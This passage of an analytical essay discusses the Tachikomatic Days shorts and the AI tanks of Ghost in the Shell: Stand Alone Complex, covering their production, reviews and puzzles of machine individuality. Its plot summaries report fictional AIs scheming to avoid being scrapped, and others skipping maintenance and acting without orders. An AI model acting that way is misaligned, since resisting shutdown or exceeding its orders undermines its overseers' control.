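# Tachikomatic Days: the Ghost in the Shell shorts in which AI tanks talk about selfhood

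## Who are the Tachikomas, and what is a "ghost" in their world?

*Tachikomatic Days* (in Japanese, *Tachikoma na Hibi*) is a set of comic animated shorts starring the Tachikomas, the talking AI tanks from the television series *Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex* (2002–2005). The shorts are about a minute each and accompany the show's 52 episodes. Newcomers need some background, because the original viewers had just watched an episode and already knew whom the tanks work for and why people in that world care whether a machine could have a "ghost".

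### The manga and the television series

Masamune Shirow's manga *Ghost in the Shell* ran in a Kodansha magazine in Japan from 1989 to 1990 and came out as a book in 1991. It opens in 2029 and follows a government security unit hunting a hacker called the Puppet Master. Shirow took the English title in homage to Arthur Koestler's book *The Ghost in the Machine*, and he filled the margins with notes on technology, society and metaphysics. Kenji Kamiyama, who later directed the television series, read the manga as a young background artist. He told Asahara (2024), in *Kenji Kamiyama on "Ghost in the Shell"*, that the amount of information in each panel overwhelmed him, and that the idea of people connecting their brains directly to the internet was shocking when few understood what the internet was.

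Mamoru Oshii turned the manga into a feature film in 1995. When he began work on a sequel, *Innocence*, the studio Production I.G wanted a television series to build interest in the meantime. In the second part of the interview with Asahara, Kamiyama says he believes the better-known candidates had all refused the job before he was offered it, since most people thought the manga could not work on television. He planned a *Ghost in the Shell* for the living room that people who had found the manga too dense could still enjoy. In *Kenji Kamiyama*, an interview on Production I.G's website, he calls the series a "cousin" to the manga and the film. It shares their characters and setting but tells its own story.

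That story fills two seasons of 26 episodes each. Season one concerns the Laughing Man, a hacker whose protest against corrupt medical companies inspires a wave of imitators. Season two, *2nd GIG*, concerns refugees whom Japan took in as cheap labour and then left without work. Kamiyama also changed the main characters' temperament. He told Asahara that Shirow's police are cynics who might scold the person they have just rescued, and that he wanted people with a plainer sense of justice. The change matters for the tanks because much of what the audience learns about them comes from how these warmer humans treat them.

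### Cyberbrains, ghosts and Section 9

*Stand Alone Complex* takes place in 2030, in a Japan that has lived through two more world wars. Many of its citizens have a cyberbrain, a human brain with implants that connect it directly to computer networks. Some people have only a simple interface, while others, usually after a severe injury, have little of the original brain left. Prosthetics are advanced enough that a person can live in an entirely artificial body.

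Hackers can break into a brain that is connected to a network. A skilled hacker can copy a person's memories without leaving a trace or take complete control of the person. The manga's Puppet Master commits his crimes through people he has hijacked this way. The Laughing Man uses a subtler hack when he confronts a company head on live television. He hacks the eyes and cameras of everyone present so that a cartoon logo appears in place of his face.

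In the world of *Ghost in the Shell*, "ghost" is the word for whatever is left of a person besides a body and memories. People ordinarily recognise themselves and one another by those two things, but in this world factories can make bodies and criminals can forge memories. The film summary in Scraps from the Loft's *Ghost in the Shell (1995)* defines the ghost as "the consciousness inhabiting the body", the body being the "shell" of the title. The characters use the word more loosely, for a mind, a soul, or whatever makes someone the same person after surgery.

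Major Motoko Kusanagi, the heroine, shows why the characters need the word "ghost". Jones (2020) points out in *Ghost Whispers*, a thesis on the series, that she has lived in a prosthetic body since she was six. She therefore has no original adult body to compare herself with. Jones argues that Kamiyama's characters keep objects of sentimental value because such objects can embody a memory when the memory itself is open to doubt. A keepsake is evidence about the past that exists outside a hackable brain. The characters hope it is also evidence of a ghost, though it is not proof.

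A full-body cyborg and a robot can be hard to tell apart from the outside, but the cyborg is usually assumed to have a ghost and the robot is not. Shirow tested that assumption from the start with the Puppet Master, an artificial intelligence from a secret government project that merges with Kusanagi's ghost at the end of the manga. In the film, it declares itself a life form and asks for political asylum. Oshii told Fujimura (2026), in *Mamoru Oshii and Kenji Kamiyama in Conversation for the First Time*, that he deliberately left open whether it was truly alive.

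Kamiyama explored the same problem through the tanks. In Tamashii Nations' *ROBOT SPIRITS Tachikoma series commercialization commemoration "Ghost in the Shell SAC_2045"*, a toy maker's interview available in English only as a rough machine translation, he describes the manga as exploring whether a ghost might persist even without a brain, and presents the Tachikoma as the character who represents that theme in his series. Unlike the Puppet Master, which has no body of its own and announces that it is alive, the Tachikomas have solid bodies and begin as equipment.

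The Tachikomas belong to Public Security Section 9, a small unit of former soldiers and police detectives that handles terrorism, computer crime and the political scandals behind both. Daisuke Aramaki, its elderly chief, deals with the ministers, and Kusanagi leads in the field. The two of her subordinates who matter most to the tanks are Batou, a burly cyborg, and Togusa, a family man with fewer implants than anyone else on the team.

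### The tanks

A Tachikoma is about the size of a saloon car. It is bright blue and built roughly like a jumping spider, with four legs, two arms and a bulbous abdomen that holds a cockpit for a human pilot. It has three white eyes on its head and a fourth under the abdomen, each with three small holes like a bowling ball's. The pilot is optional, since each tank has its own AI and normally takes spoken orders and works out the rest for itself. The franchise calls such a machine a "think-tank", as a pun.

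A Tachikoma is a weapon, though it looks like a toy. Its right arm holds a machine gun, and its snout takes either a grenade launcher or a six-barrelled Gatling gun. Wheels in its feet let it drive fast in any direction. It can also leap long distances, climb walls, hang from ceilings and switch on a camouflage that makes it nearly invisible. It swings from buildings on wires, which it shoots out as a liquid that hardens in the air. A cable in its left arm plugs into other machines. Its thin armour stops small bullets, but heavy weapons and explosives easily wreck the tank.

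Section 9 starts with nine Tachikomas, which talk like bright, excitable children. They constantly ask questions and get carried away by the answers, though they are competent in a fight. Sakiko Tamagawa voices all of them in Japanese, while the English dub uses nine actresses, which makes the tanks easier to tell apart by ear.

The Tachikomas are cute partly by design and partly by luck. In February 2005, a fan in Hollywood asked Kamiyama why the tanks are so cute. He replied that the body combines three round balls, and that people find round things adorable, as they do babies, according to the Anime News Network forum thread *Kenji Kamiyama and Mitsuhisa Ishikawa Q&A Transcript* (2005). Tamagawa's voice then proved cuter than the staff had expected. Kamiyama gave Tamashii Nations a more theoretical explanation: people are uneasy around a robot that looks almost human but love a round machine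 that does not resemble them, and such a machine becomes stranger the more humanely it behaves. The shape lets viewers grow fond of the tanks before wondering whether the machines have selves.

The Tachikomas also gave the writers a source of comedy. Before the premiere, Kamiyama told Macdonald (2002), in *Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex Interview*, that the series would have humour, but that its characters would not suddenly deform for a laugh as Shirow's do in the manga. With the human characters drawn realistically, much of the comedy came from the machines. Yoshiki Sakurai, one of the scriptwriters, recalls in Production I.G's *Behind the Scenes Part 3* that the Tachikomas served as comic relief, letting him reset the tone of a serious scene with a joke. But Kamiyama told Tamashii Nations that he thought of the Tachikoma as a "heroine more than a device", and that he had prepared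 its part in the last episode of season one from the beginning, while everyone took it for a pet robot.

### From Fuchikoma to Tachikoma

The manga has the same kind of tank, called the Fuchikoma. According to the Ghost in the Shell Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, it has the same innocent curiosity, teases its operators and plays poker in its free time. One Fuchikoma turns up at a murder scene, asks to see a picture of the victim and is disgusted by it. So Shirow invented the childishness more than a decade before the series. Oshii left the Fuchikomas out of his film. Shinji Aramaki, who later co-directed a sequel series with Kamiyama, told Tamashii Nations that this had shocked him as a fan of the manga. Colleagues warned Kamiyama that such a machine would be difficult to animate for television, but he thought the work needed it.

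His reason for not using the Fuchikoma is harder to establish. Sakurai told Macdonald in August 2002 that Shirow "designed and named Tachikoma" as the equivalent of the manga's tank, and Kamiyama confirmed in Hollywood that Shirow drew it exclusively for the television series. Neither gave a reason. Fans often say that the studio could not use the Fuchikoma. The best support for this is a post in the same 2005 forum thread by a user called Cyan Bloodbane, who had asked about it at the Hollywood event. As the user remembered the answer, Shirow had used the Fuchikoma in other projects and the legal paperwork was not ready, so with time short he designed a new machine. The paperwork arrived during work on the second episode, but the studio had already started with the Tachikoma and chose to keep it.

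This is one fan's memory of an answer, written down about a month later. The published transcript cannot confirm the exchange because it comes from a tape of a later session that day. Still, the account fits what Sakurai and Kamiyama said on the record, and its details are odd enough to be believable. If it is right, the usual explanation needs correcting, because the obstacle was a delay that ended before the series was far into production.

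The new tank was taller than the old one. Kamiyama told Tamashii Nations that the manga's Fuchikoma can climb into a manhole because artists can take liberties with scale in a drawing, but that he found this impossible in the fully computer-animated *SAC_2045* (2020–2022). The Fuchikoma returned in *The Ghost in the Shell*, a Science SARU television series that began on 7 July 2026, according to its official site. In *Science Saru's The Ghost In The Shell Exceeded Our Expectations* (Colbert, 2026), the reviewer Chris Person calls the series' loyalty to Shirow's manga "nuts".

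### What Section 9 makes of them

Every night Section 9 synchronises the Tachikomas, merging their memories so that each starts the next day with the same ones. Some translations call this "parallelization". The routine shapes how the humans see the tanks. It should make them interchangeable, but they still develop distinct personalities.

Batou picks out one Tachikoma as his own, refuses to take any other on assignment, and brings it natural oil as a treat instead of the synthetic lubricant the others get. The tank is as devoted to him as an overexcited child and calls itself Batou's personal Tachikoma. He treats it as one might treat a favourite dog or a young nephew, without offering a theory about machine minds to justify doing so. His affection has consequences for the whole group, because each night all the Tachikomas acquire his tank's memories of that day.

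Togusa thinks this is sentimental. When he says within their hearing that they are just machines, the Tachikomas indignantly accuse him of bigotry. The scene is funny but awkward for Togusa, because if he is right, nobody was there to insult. Relations between him and the tanks stay prickly, and an episode of *2nd GIG* returns to the quarrel. Fittingly, the sceptic is the man with the fewest implants. Batou and Kusanagi are largely machine themselves, so they have less reason to think that what a body is made of settles the matter.

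Kusanagi shows the tanks little tenderness, but she takes the possibility that they are changing more seriously than either man does, and treats it primarily as a risk. In the manga she orders their AI monitored for unwanted emotional development, in case it leads to a robot uprising. In season one she bans the natural oil once the tanks begin to behave oddly, then withdraws them from duty and sends them back to the laboratory. She has a team to keep alive, and a weapon that has begun to wonder about its own existence may hesitate at the wrong moment. But she does not share Togusa's denial. When the Tachikomas return to service in *2nd GIG*, she limits the compulsory synchronisation to essential data and lets each keep its own personality.

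## What are the Tachikomatic Days shorts, and what happens in them?

*Tachikomatic Days* is a series of computer-animated shorts starring the Tachikomas, who share the main episodes with a team of police officers and a political conspiracy. Each season has 26 shorts, one per episode.

The shorts are comic, but their full Japanese title puts the label *Section9 Science File* before *Tachikoma na Hibi*, which makes them sound like an educational programme. *Hibi* means "days", and the particle *na* links an adjective to a noun, so "Tachikoma" is used as an adjective. The English title does the same with the invented word "Tachikomatic".

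### Who made them

Anime News Network's *Tachikomatic Days (OAV)* lists Production I.G as the animation producer, Matruka as the writer and Mikichan as the animator. The last two are probably pen names. Yoko Kanno composed the music for both the main series and the shorts. The *Stand Alone Complex CD-BOX* included music from the shorts, some of it previously unreleased, on a memory stick styled after a Tachikoma.

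The main series already used computer models for its tanks and shaded them to look hand-drawn, according to the fan wiki All the Tropes on its page *Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex*. The makers of the shorts could presumably start from the same models.

Sakiko Tamagawa again voices the tanks in Japanese. For the English version, Anime News Network credits twelve actresses, eight of whom also play Tachikomas in the main series. Mary Claypool, who worked on the English scripts for the main series, also wrote the English script for the shorts.

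### Television or DVD?

Sources disagree about whether Japanese viewers first saw the shorts on television or on DVD. Anime News Network writes that they "come with each" DVD of the series. Otaku Den's database entry, *Tachikomatic Days*, lists them as playing after each episode and dates the first 26 from 1 October 2002 to 25 March 2003. Those are also the broadcast dates of season one, so whoever compiled the entry may have copied them from the episodes.

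Other databases are also inconsistent. Knovie's *Specials* also lists the shorts as airing with the episodes, but it dates all of the season one shorts to two days in December 2002, three months before the season ended, so these cannot be the dates on which a channel showed them one by one. The database entry *2nd GIG - Tachikoma na Hibi* gives a starting date of 10 September 2004 for the second season's shorts, months after the episodes began to air. A DVD release is more likely, but the dates are too inconsistent to rule out a Japanese broadcast.

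The American release is easier to follow because each short comes at the end of its episode on the DVDs, so a viewer who lets the disc run will see it. Rob Lineberger, reviewing *Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex (Volume 1)* for the website DVD Verdict in August 2004, praised the distributor, Bandai, for including the shorts as regular material rather than advertising them as extras. He presumed that they had originally run alongside the episodes.

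Adult Swim, the late-night block on the American channel Cartoon Network, left the shorts out when it broadcast the series, as Lawrence Person notes in *DVD Review of Ghost in the Shell*. It did offer them through its online video service. Adult Swim in Australia and the British channel AnimeCentral broadcast them with the episodes. American television viewers could follow both seasons without the shorts, so the main plot does not depend on them.

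### What the tanks do

Few published accounts describe individual shorts. Knovie lists all 52 by number without describing a scene, and its general summary describes them as a look into the tanks' "collective minds". Reviewers usually gave the shorts a sentence or two at the end of a long article. These accounts are too brief to show how many of the 52 touch on ghosts, individuality or death, but the scenes and situations they mention are comic.

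The first American DVD holds episodes 1 to 4 and their shorts, which Lineberger describes as exploring "the comic side of cyber-tanks learning to read and talk". This premise fits awkwardly with the main story, in which the Tachikomas speak fluently from the first episode. It makes more sense as a joke, because the tanks already talk like excitable children and the shorts take the resemblance literally by giving them a child's lessons. A machine learning to speak could also begin a story about a mind taking shape, but Lineberger mentions only the comedy.

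In another short, a Tachikoma blushes. All the Tropes lists this under "Blush Sticker", its name for the coloured marks cartoonists put on a character's cheeks, but does not identify the episode the short follows. The joke is that a machine with no blood or skin shows a human sign of embarrassment. Kamiyama meant to avoid this kind of cartoon shorthand in the main series, but the shorts let the animators be sillier.

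The shorts also kept the Tachikomas on screen when the plot had taken them away. Carlo Santos, reviewing the fifth DVD of *Stand Alone Complex* for Anime News Network, found episodes 17 to 20 colder because Section 9 had sent the Tachikomas back to the laboratory. He missed "the chirpy blue tanks" and hoped they would return before the end. But each of those episodes has its own short, so DVD viewers could see the Tachikomas clowning a minute or two after an episode without them, which must have softened their absence.

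In his review of the third DVD, Santos likes the shorts, calling them a "cute, irreverent counterpoint to the series", but warns that their humour is not for everyone. He does not credit them with depth, though he calls episode 12, the last on the disc, "adorable yet profound". In that episode, a runaway Tachikoma befriends a girl looking for her dog.

Person's review is similar. He takes the series seriously as science fiction and says its main theme is the line between human and machine, but he mentions the shorts only in a parenthesis about the DVDs, as "humorous, slightly surreal vignettes". Lineberger, who was "not thrilled" with the Tachikomas, calls the shorts a "bemusing comic take on an intense series". All three were reviewing season one, so their opinions are a weaker guide to the shorts for *2nd GIG*.

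### The later shorts

Production I.G also made shorts beyond the original 52. A fan disc released on 25 February 2004 has three, each about a minute long, according to the database entry *Tachikoma na Hibi - Interval*. The studio also condensed each season's main plot into a compilation film. *The Laughing Man*, the season one film, came with a two-minute short, which *The Laughing Man - Tachikoma na Hibi* dates to 23 September 2005. The DVD of *Individual Eleven*, the *2nd GIG* film, also had shorts, according to AnimeOshi's entry on them.

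The best-documented short, *Uchikomatic Days*, is about the Uchikomas, the plainer tanks that have replaced the Tachikomas. It accompanies the home release of *Solid State Society*, the 2006 film that follows *2nd GIG*. John Sinnott, in DVD Talk's column *AnimeTalk*, gives its length as four and a half minutes and calls it a cute account of the Uchikomas' origins, "sort of".

LiveChart's *Solid State Society - Uchikoma* describes a short about the birth of the Uchikomas, "ugly duckling" machines who are also presented as a musical act called the A.I. Tough Guy Uchikomas. They are rising stars who will perform at a New Year's Eve party in Harima, a city built for academic research. Much of the joke depends on knowing that in the film, the Uchikomas are a disappointing substitute for the tanks that Section 9 has lost.

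In 2007 the Tachikomas got their own series on Animax, a Japanese anime channel, starting in spring according to Hoshika's entry on *Tachikomatic Days*. It has twelve three-minute instalments, each long enough for a small story, while the original shorts had room for little more than a gag. The instalments draw on "Japanese and Orthodox folklore" instead of accompanying particular episodes, according to LiveChart's entry on the television series. "Orthodox" is probably a clumsy translation of a word for "traditional". A Blu-ray box later collected the folktale series with the earlier Tachikoma shorts.

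## How do machines that share every memory become individuals?

Mamoru Oshii left the tanks out of his own film, but he is intrigued by what Kamiyama did with them. In the conversation between the two directors that Fujimura recorded, Oshii explains why a synchronised Tachikoma should not be able to have its own personality. If Section 9 copies each tank's memory to all the others, they all hold the same information, no original remains, and any difference between them should vanish. "And yet," he says, "they go on to acquire distinct personalities."

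By the middle of season one, the tanks have clearly different personalities. Batou's tank behaves like a hyperactive child, and a more logical one acts as its straight man. Another is a little slow and struggles to follow when the rest discuss what it means to be alive, and another is a bookworm. Yet they all start each morning with the same memories of everything the nine tanks have done.

### Nine memories of one girl

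Episode 12, "Escape From", is the clearest case. Early one morning Batou's tank switches itself on, leaves the storage bay and wanders into the city. It meets Miki, a small girl searching for her lost dog, who puts a dog collar on it. Jonathan Klotz explains in a review for the website Giant Freakin Robot that Miki already knows the dog is dead. Her parents told her it had run away, and she has gone along with the story to put off her grief. The Tachikoma tries to understand, then goes home with a cyberbrain it found at a market. Technicians test it to find out why it left.

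The rest of the episode concerns the cyberbrain, which holds the ghost of a film director. Inside it, an audience watches a film in a cinema, and the film is so beautiful that nobody wants to leave. It moves Kusanagi to tears, but she tells the director that people who only project themselves into someone else's dreams might as well be dead. She is talking about the audience, but her objection also fits the tanks, since each of them takes in the memories of eight others every night.

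After synchronisation, all nine Tachikomas remember meeting Miki. In a later episode they argue about which of them actually met her, but they can't settle it from memory because they all have the same one. Then Batou calls for his own tank and only one raises its hand. As it leaves with him, it remarks with quiet surprise that it must have been the one that met her.

This scene separates ideas that Oshii's puzzle combines. The nine machines in the storage bay are separate machines even if they are indistinguishable, like nine coins from the same mint. Only one of them drove into the city that morning, and synchronisation cannot change that. The original disappears only in the sense that nobody can identify it by comparing memories.

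Two tanks differ in character if they respond differently to the same thing, as the bookworm and the hyperactive tank do. These differences are the main difficulty, because people usually explain character at least partly by experience, and the tanks share all their experience.

A tank could also have its own character and still not know which tank it is, which is the problem in the argument over Miki. The tank can work out that it met her by connecting the runaway with Batou's favourite and recognising itself as the favourite. Philosophers call this recognition a "self-locating" belief because it concerns one's own place in the world. A complete description of the nine tanks would not supply it. But one tank raised its hand while the other eight kept theirs down, so the merging must leave each machine with at least some information about which one it is.

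In *This Is My Body*, Hideaki Tazaki (2024), a Japanese theorist of the body and society, takes the confusion as a sign that the tanks have no sense of being unique individuals. The raised hand suggests that he goes too far. Batou's tank has lost track of who had an experience, but it knows when Batou is calling it and can work out the rest by reasoning.

### The debate in "Machines Désirantes"

Episode 15 begins with Section 9 testing a new sniping device and finding flaws in it, according to Plex's streaming entry for the episode, *SA: Time of the Machines*. While the humans meet to discuss the device's fate, the Tachikomas start to worry that they could be scrapped next. Production I.G's *Episode 15* adds that they have noticed a slight change in Kusanagi's manner and concluded that Section 9 is going to dispose of them. They are nearly right, since she is already considering how the unit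 would manage without them.

The tanks debate at length about life, ghosts, AI and their own reason for existing, and revisit incidents from earlier episodes. The season had already raised these subjects through other machines. In episode 2, a colleague connects a dead engineer's brain to a tank, and the engineer drives it to his parents' house to show them his new steel body. In episode 3, a man who loves an android of an obsolete model spreads a virus that makes the others of her type destroy themselves, so that she will be unique. He assumes that nothing can be an individual while it has duplicates, but the Tachikomas become individuals without any of their duplicates being destroyed.

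Their debate suggests that the tanks are not interchangeable. Nine copies of one mind could take assigned sides in an argument, but these tanks hold different opinions, and some follow the discussion better than others. The debate also creates a problem for the tanks, because the better they argue about whether they are alive, the more reason they give Kusanagi to worry.

The tanks finally agree on a bizarre scheme to win Kusanagi over, but it does not save them. She tells Batou that Section 9 will disarm them and ship them back to the laboratory for analysis. She thinks their AI is developing too fast and doubts that it is safe to take them into battle. Batou is unhappy but has to comply.

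Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology, offers a reason to see the same change as an improvement. Torrents explains in *Máquinas con alma* that, for Simondon, a better machine is one that keeps a margin of indeterminacy, which leaves it open to information from outside, rather than one that is more automatic. He imagined people working among such machines as a conductor works with an orchestra. But Kusanagi has to predict what a weapon will do, and that margin makes prediction harder.

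### Why "desiring-machines"?

The episode's French title means "desiring-machines", a central concept in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Plex wrongly credits the book to Deleuze alone. Deleuze and Guattari argue that desire is productive, rather than a lack of something a person wants. In their account, it works by connecting one thing to another, as a baby's mouth connects to a breast, and they call the connected things machines.

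Deleuze and Guattari use the word "machine" very broadly. Reid's article on another anime, *Escape Vectors, Gravitational Pulls, and Machine Ontology*, defines a machine as a system that transforms inputs into outputs, and describes Deleuze's position as the claim that everything is a machine. In *Anti-Oedipus*, the self is a by-product of what machines do, so there can be desires before there is a person.

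Yoshiki Sakurai, who wrote both this episode and episode 12, may have intended only a pun, since the Tachikomas are machines and plainly want something. But the idea also undercuts Togusa's remark that they are just machines. If people are machines too, calling the Tachikomas machines doesn't settle whether they have selves. And if wanting can come before having a self, the tanks don't need to prove they have ghosts for their wish to survive to be taken seriously.

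### Oil and favouritism

An explanation of the tanks' individuality must account for both the differences that arise during the day, which are fairly easy to explain, and those that remain after the tanks next merge their memories, which are harder to explain.

Section 9 first suspects the natural oil that Batou gives his tank. The oil dissolves some of the proteins in the neurochip, the component that runs the tank's AI. This could explain how a difference survives synchronisation, which copies memories but does not repair chips. Batou's tank could start the morning with the same memories as the others and still process them differently. But the other eight tanks run on synthetic oil, so the damage might explain why Batou's tank wakes early and runs away, but it cannot explain why a different tank likes books.

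The oil may matter more as a gift than for its chemical effects. *The Ghost in the Shell* (2026), a review of the new television series on the blog With Eyes East, says the oil has always been confusing but that in *Stand Alone Complex* it highlights Batou's relationship with the tanks. A caption in Fujimura's article also starts from Batou's affection, tracing the first signs of individuality to the unit he favoured. It adds that synchronisation shared the memory until all the Tachikomas had gradually acquired distinct personalities.

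This explains well how a change in one tank could reach the rest, but not why the tanks changed in different directions. Nine tanks remember being Batou's favourite, and that memory alone should have made them all more like his tank.

Favouritism does explain one lasting difference, because part of it lies in Batou rather than in the tanks. Synchronisation can make all nine remember his affection, but he still knows which machine is his and chooses it again the next day. His tank therefore has a different working life from the others, however often Section 9 merges their memories. That could shape its character over time, but like the oil, it mainly separates one tank from the other eight.

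### Curiosity

The last episode of season one instead attributes the differences among all the Tachikomas to their curiosity. Curiosity can turn a trivial difference into a large one. Suppose two tanks with identical minds are parked at opposite ends of a street. Each investigates whatever is nearest, and what it finds leads it to the next question. By evening, they have had very different days.

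Synchronisation might even encourage the tanks to become individuals. When they all have the same memories, a tank can learn little from its companions, so a curious one has to look for something that none of them has done. The tanks would then become different from one another again every day.

But curiosity alone does not explain why the same tank keeps reading from one day to the next. After the tanks merge their memories, all nine know what the reader found in its book, and any of them might want another. Saying that one tank is regularly more curious about books than the others assumes the individual character that needs explaining.

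### Bodies

The explanation on screen is curiosity, but Kamiyama's own is that the Tachikomas have bodies. He told Fujimura that differences inevitably emerge once there is a physical form, and that they persist even through synchronisation. His view carries more weight than an interpreter's, since he told Asahara that he ended up rewriting almost everything in the series himself, from the scripts to the storyboards. But he was speaking more than twenty years later, and he cautiously described the explanation as something he had imagined.

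The body and curiosity fit together well as explanations. A tank's body puts it in one place with one view of what is happening, and its curiosity makes it act on what it sees, which accounts for the differences that arise in a day. The body could also explain the differences that last, because transferring memories doesn't change it. The chip damaged by oil is the best example in the series, and ordinary wear might have smaller effects. Kamiyama does not say how a worn joint or a slightly different camera could produce a taste for reading, so his view is promising but incomplete on this point.

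Oshii makes a stronger claim in the same conversation, that neither intelligence nor emotion can exist without a body. Kamiyama's explanation does not require this, because bodies could make minds diverge even if minds could exist without them.

### Angels and paper books

Tazaki also traces individuality to the body, but through medieval theology. Christian thinkers held that a dog combines a form, which it shares with other dogs, and a particular portion of matter, which makes it this dog. Angels were a problem because they have no matter. Thomas Aquinas, whose *Summa* Tazaki lists among his references, concluded that no two angels can belong to the same species, since they would have no matter to distinguish them.

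Angels also have no need to learn. An angel would know a distant digit of pi without having to calculate it, as a human must. Tazaki thinks that synchronised Tachikomas come close to this. They can download a book instead of reading it and pass the contents to one another without loss. Each time they merge their memories, the differences produced by their separate bodies disappear, so matter no longer seems to make them individuals.

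Then one of the Tachikomas starts to enjoy reading paper books through its optical sensors. It could take in all the words at once as data, but it chooses to spend time with them. Tazaki sees this as learning in the human sense, which happens gradually and through a body. He thinks a self forms in the same way in people, who need time to make other people's words and tools their own. By reading, the Tachikomas resist becoming the angels they resemble when they synchronise.

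That explains how one tank becomes a reader during the day better than it explains how the difference lasts once Section 9 has merged the memories. After the merge, every tank remembers the book and presumably remembers enjoying it. If only one remains a bookworm, remembering a practice must be different from having it. A person who received all of a pianist's memories would still have untrained fingers. Perhaps a reading habit also belongs partly to the machine that formed it, in how it moves its eyes or what holds its attention. Tazaki's emphasis on physical practice is compatible with this answer, though he does not develop it.

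Simondon rejected the scheme of form and matter. Torrents explains that he thought it a mistake to look for a principle that exists before the individual and makes it one. For Simondon, an individual is never finished and develops together with its surroundings. Torrents discusses other anime, including Oshii's film, but the objection also suits the Tachikomas, since it suggests that no single ingredient made Batou's tank what it is. The tank has a damaged chip because Batou is fond of it, and his fondness also affects how it spends its days. Synchronisation interrupts this process every night, but it starts again with Batou in the morning.

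### Looser synchronisation in *2nd GIG*

In *2nd GIG* the tanks choose whether to share sensations and any information beyond the essentials. This removes most of Oshii's puzzle, since tanks that keep much of their experience to themselves can become individuals for the same reasons people do.

The new arrangement makes the body's role less clear, however. The tanks now also work inside computer networks, where they appear as avatars and cannot operate their physical bodies while they are there. Their AI runs on servers aboard a satellite. Since they keep their personalities throughout, those personalities cannot be stored only in their bodies. Kamiyama could still be right that having bodies made the tanks different from one another in the first place.

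This season's fifteenth episode, "PAT.", returns to the tanks' independence. Some of them skip a maintenance procedure to investigate a terrorist group on their own, according to Production I.G's *Episode 15* page for *2nd GIG*, and this time even Batou is uneasy. Professor Asuda, who developed their neurochip, disappears after an explosion at the AI laboratory. When the Tachikomas analyse him, they experience déjà vu, although their memories contain no record of him. He had left a trace of himself in them when engineers rebuilt them after season one.

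All the tanks carry this trace, so it cannot be what makes them different. But it shows that a Tachikoma's mind contains more than the memories it can look up, and any explanation of lasting differences needs something beyond those memories. If a tank's reactions depend partly on things outside its record of events, Section 9 can give nine tanks the same record without making them identical.

### Tools and personalities

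In his conversation with Oshii, published on 24 March 2026, Kamiyama also compared the Tachikomas' world with real AI. He had expected machines to assert their autonomy and was somewhat unsatisfied that none had declared itself a life form, as the Puppet Master does. He said that identical information still led to identical results, which he called "the inherent limitation of a tool". By that standard, the Tachikomas of season one are not tools, because they can share all their memories and still disagree. In his view, real AI had turned into "a highly sophisticated search tool". Oshii thought it entirely possible that AI would one day outgrow this role and think in ways quite unlike people.

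## Do the Tachikomas die, and do they have ghosts?

Near the end of each season, Tachikomas destroy themselves to save other people. Both times, Tachikomas later return to work for Section 9, so it isn't obvious that any of them died.

### Three tanks save Batou

By episode 25 of season one, "Barrage", Section 9 has officially ceased to exist. Its investigation has reached a powerful politician, but the prime minister has an election to win and turns on the unit instead. A naval commando force called the Umibozu storms its headquarters and hunts down its members. Most of the Tachikomas are locked in the laboratory or already in pieces, but three work in civilian jobs. Batou's tank is still blue, and the other two are now painted yellow and silver.

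The three tanks see the attack, leave their jobs without orders and meet in the ruins of headquarters. They find Batou at Kusanagi's apartment, where he has gone to fetch a wristwatch she has kept through many changes of body. He has beaten the first commandos but is losing to a soldier in an armoured suit. The silver tank rescues him, and the attackers promptly destroy it. The other two then join in an attack they cannot survive, while Batou watches in distress from a terrace. Kusanagi arrives, collects the tanks' memory chips and takes him to safety.

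Jones links the tanks' decision to the title of the series. A "stand alone complex" occurs when many individuals have the same idea independently, as the Laughing Man's imitators seem to. The three tanks fit this description only loosely, because they had spent months merging their memories, and we might expect copies of one mind to agree. Their agreement is better evidence that Batou mattered to all of them than that each had its own mind.

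### What a backup restores

Between the seasons, engineers restore the laboratory tanks from backups, upgrade their AI and load it into a new fleet. How much of a tank's memory this preserves depends on when someone last copied it. Suppose a tank synchronises its memories one night and an explosion destroys it at noon the next day. A new machine with the stored memories would remember everything except that morning. If having the same memories makes it the same tank, it has survived with a gap, like a person who cannot remember an accident.

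The gap would be larger for the three tanks that saved Batou. They had left Section 9, so they had presumably stopped synchronising with the others. A backup from before their departure would not include their memories of civilian life, their decision to return or the fight. Unless the engineers could read the chips that Kusanagi collected, a restored tank would have to be told that it had saved Batou.

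Memories may not be enough to restore the same Tachikoma, since a new chip would lack the changes that natural oil made in the old one. If Kamiyama is right that bodies made the tanks individuals, a new body would not restore quite the same individual either, though he does not draw that conclusion.

A tank could also lose its mind while its body survived. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*'s 2021 entry on the series notes that a Tachikoma refers to *Flowers for Algernon* during season one. In Daniel Keyes's story, an operation makes a man with a low IQ brilliant, but he then loses his new intelligence. The comparison suits the Tachikomas because their owners worry that the tanks have become too clever.

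When the three tanks went to help Batou, they had little reason to expect that anyone would restore them. The government had disbanded Section 9, and the laboratory was taking Tachikomas apart. The tanks plainly wanted to survive, since they had schemed to avoid being scrapped ten episodes earlier. They gave that up for Batou, which was a sacrifice even though they were later repaired.

### Dr. Asuda, the tanks' father

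In the *2nd GIG* episode "PAT.", the Tachikomas puzzle over a feeling that they are looking down at themselves from above. The feeling is fairly accurate, because their AI is aboard a satellite.

Dr. Asuda, who developed the Tachikomas' neurochip alone, provides the explanation. They regard him as their father. He is a state-funded scientist and cannot hold patents on his inventions in Japan, so he tries to defect to North America. Section 9 catches him at the airport. On the journey back, Batou's tank asks whether he is its father.

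Asuda admits that he left a secret program in the Tachikomas that makes them remember him instinctively. He wanted some record of his achievement, since the law did not provide one. Kusanagi orders him to remove the program, and he gives up this sentimental gesture to keep the AI from breaking down again.

The program would have preserved a sense of Asuda after his death, but nobody would have mistaken it for him. A backup holds far more of a Tachikoma than this program held of its inventor. Still, the comparison shows why storing something of an individual may not keep that individual alive.

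### The satellite over Dejima

The finale of *2nd GIG* takes place around Dejima, an island near Nagasaki where refugees have declared independence. An intelligence official has engineered the conflict, and Japanese forces are attacking. Through a satellite, the Tachikomas spot a submarine armed with nuclear missiles that belongs to the American Empire, a power that emerged from the third world war. They cannot hack the submarine to learn its orders, but they conclude that it is about to destroy the island. The submarine's missiles climb into the stratosphere before coming down, so nobody could trace the attack back to it.

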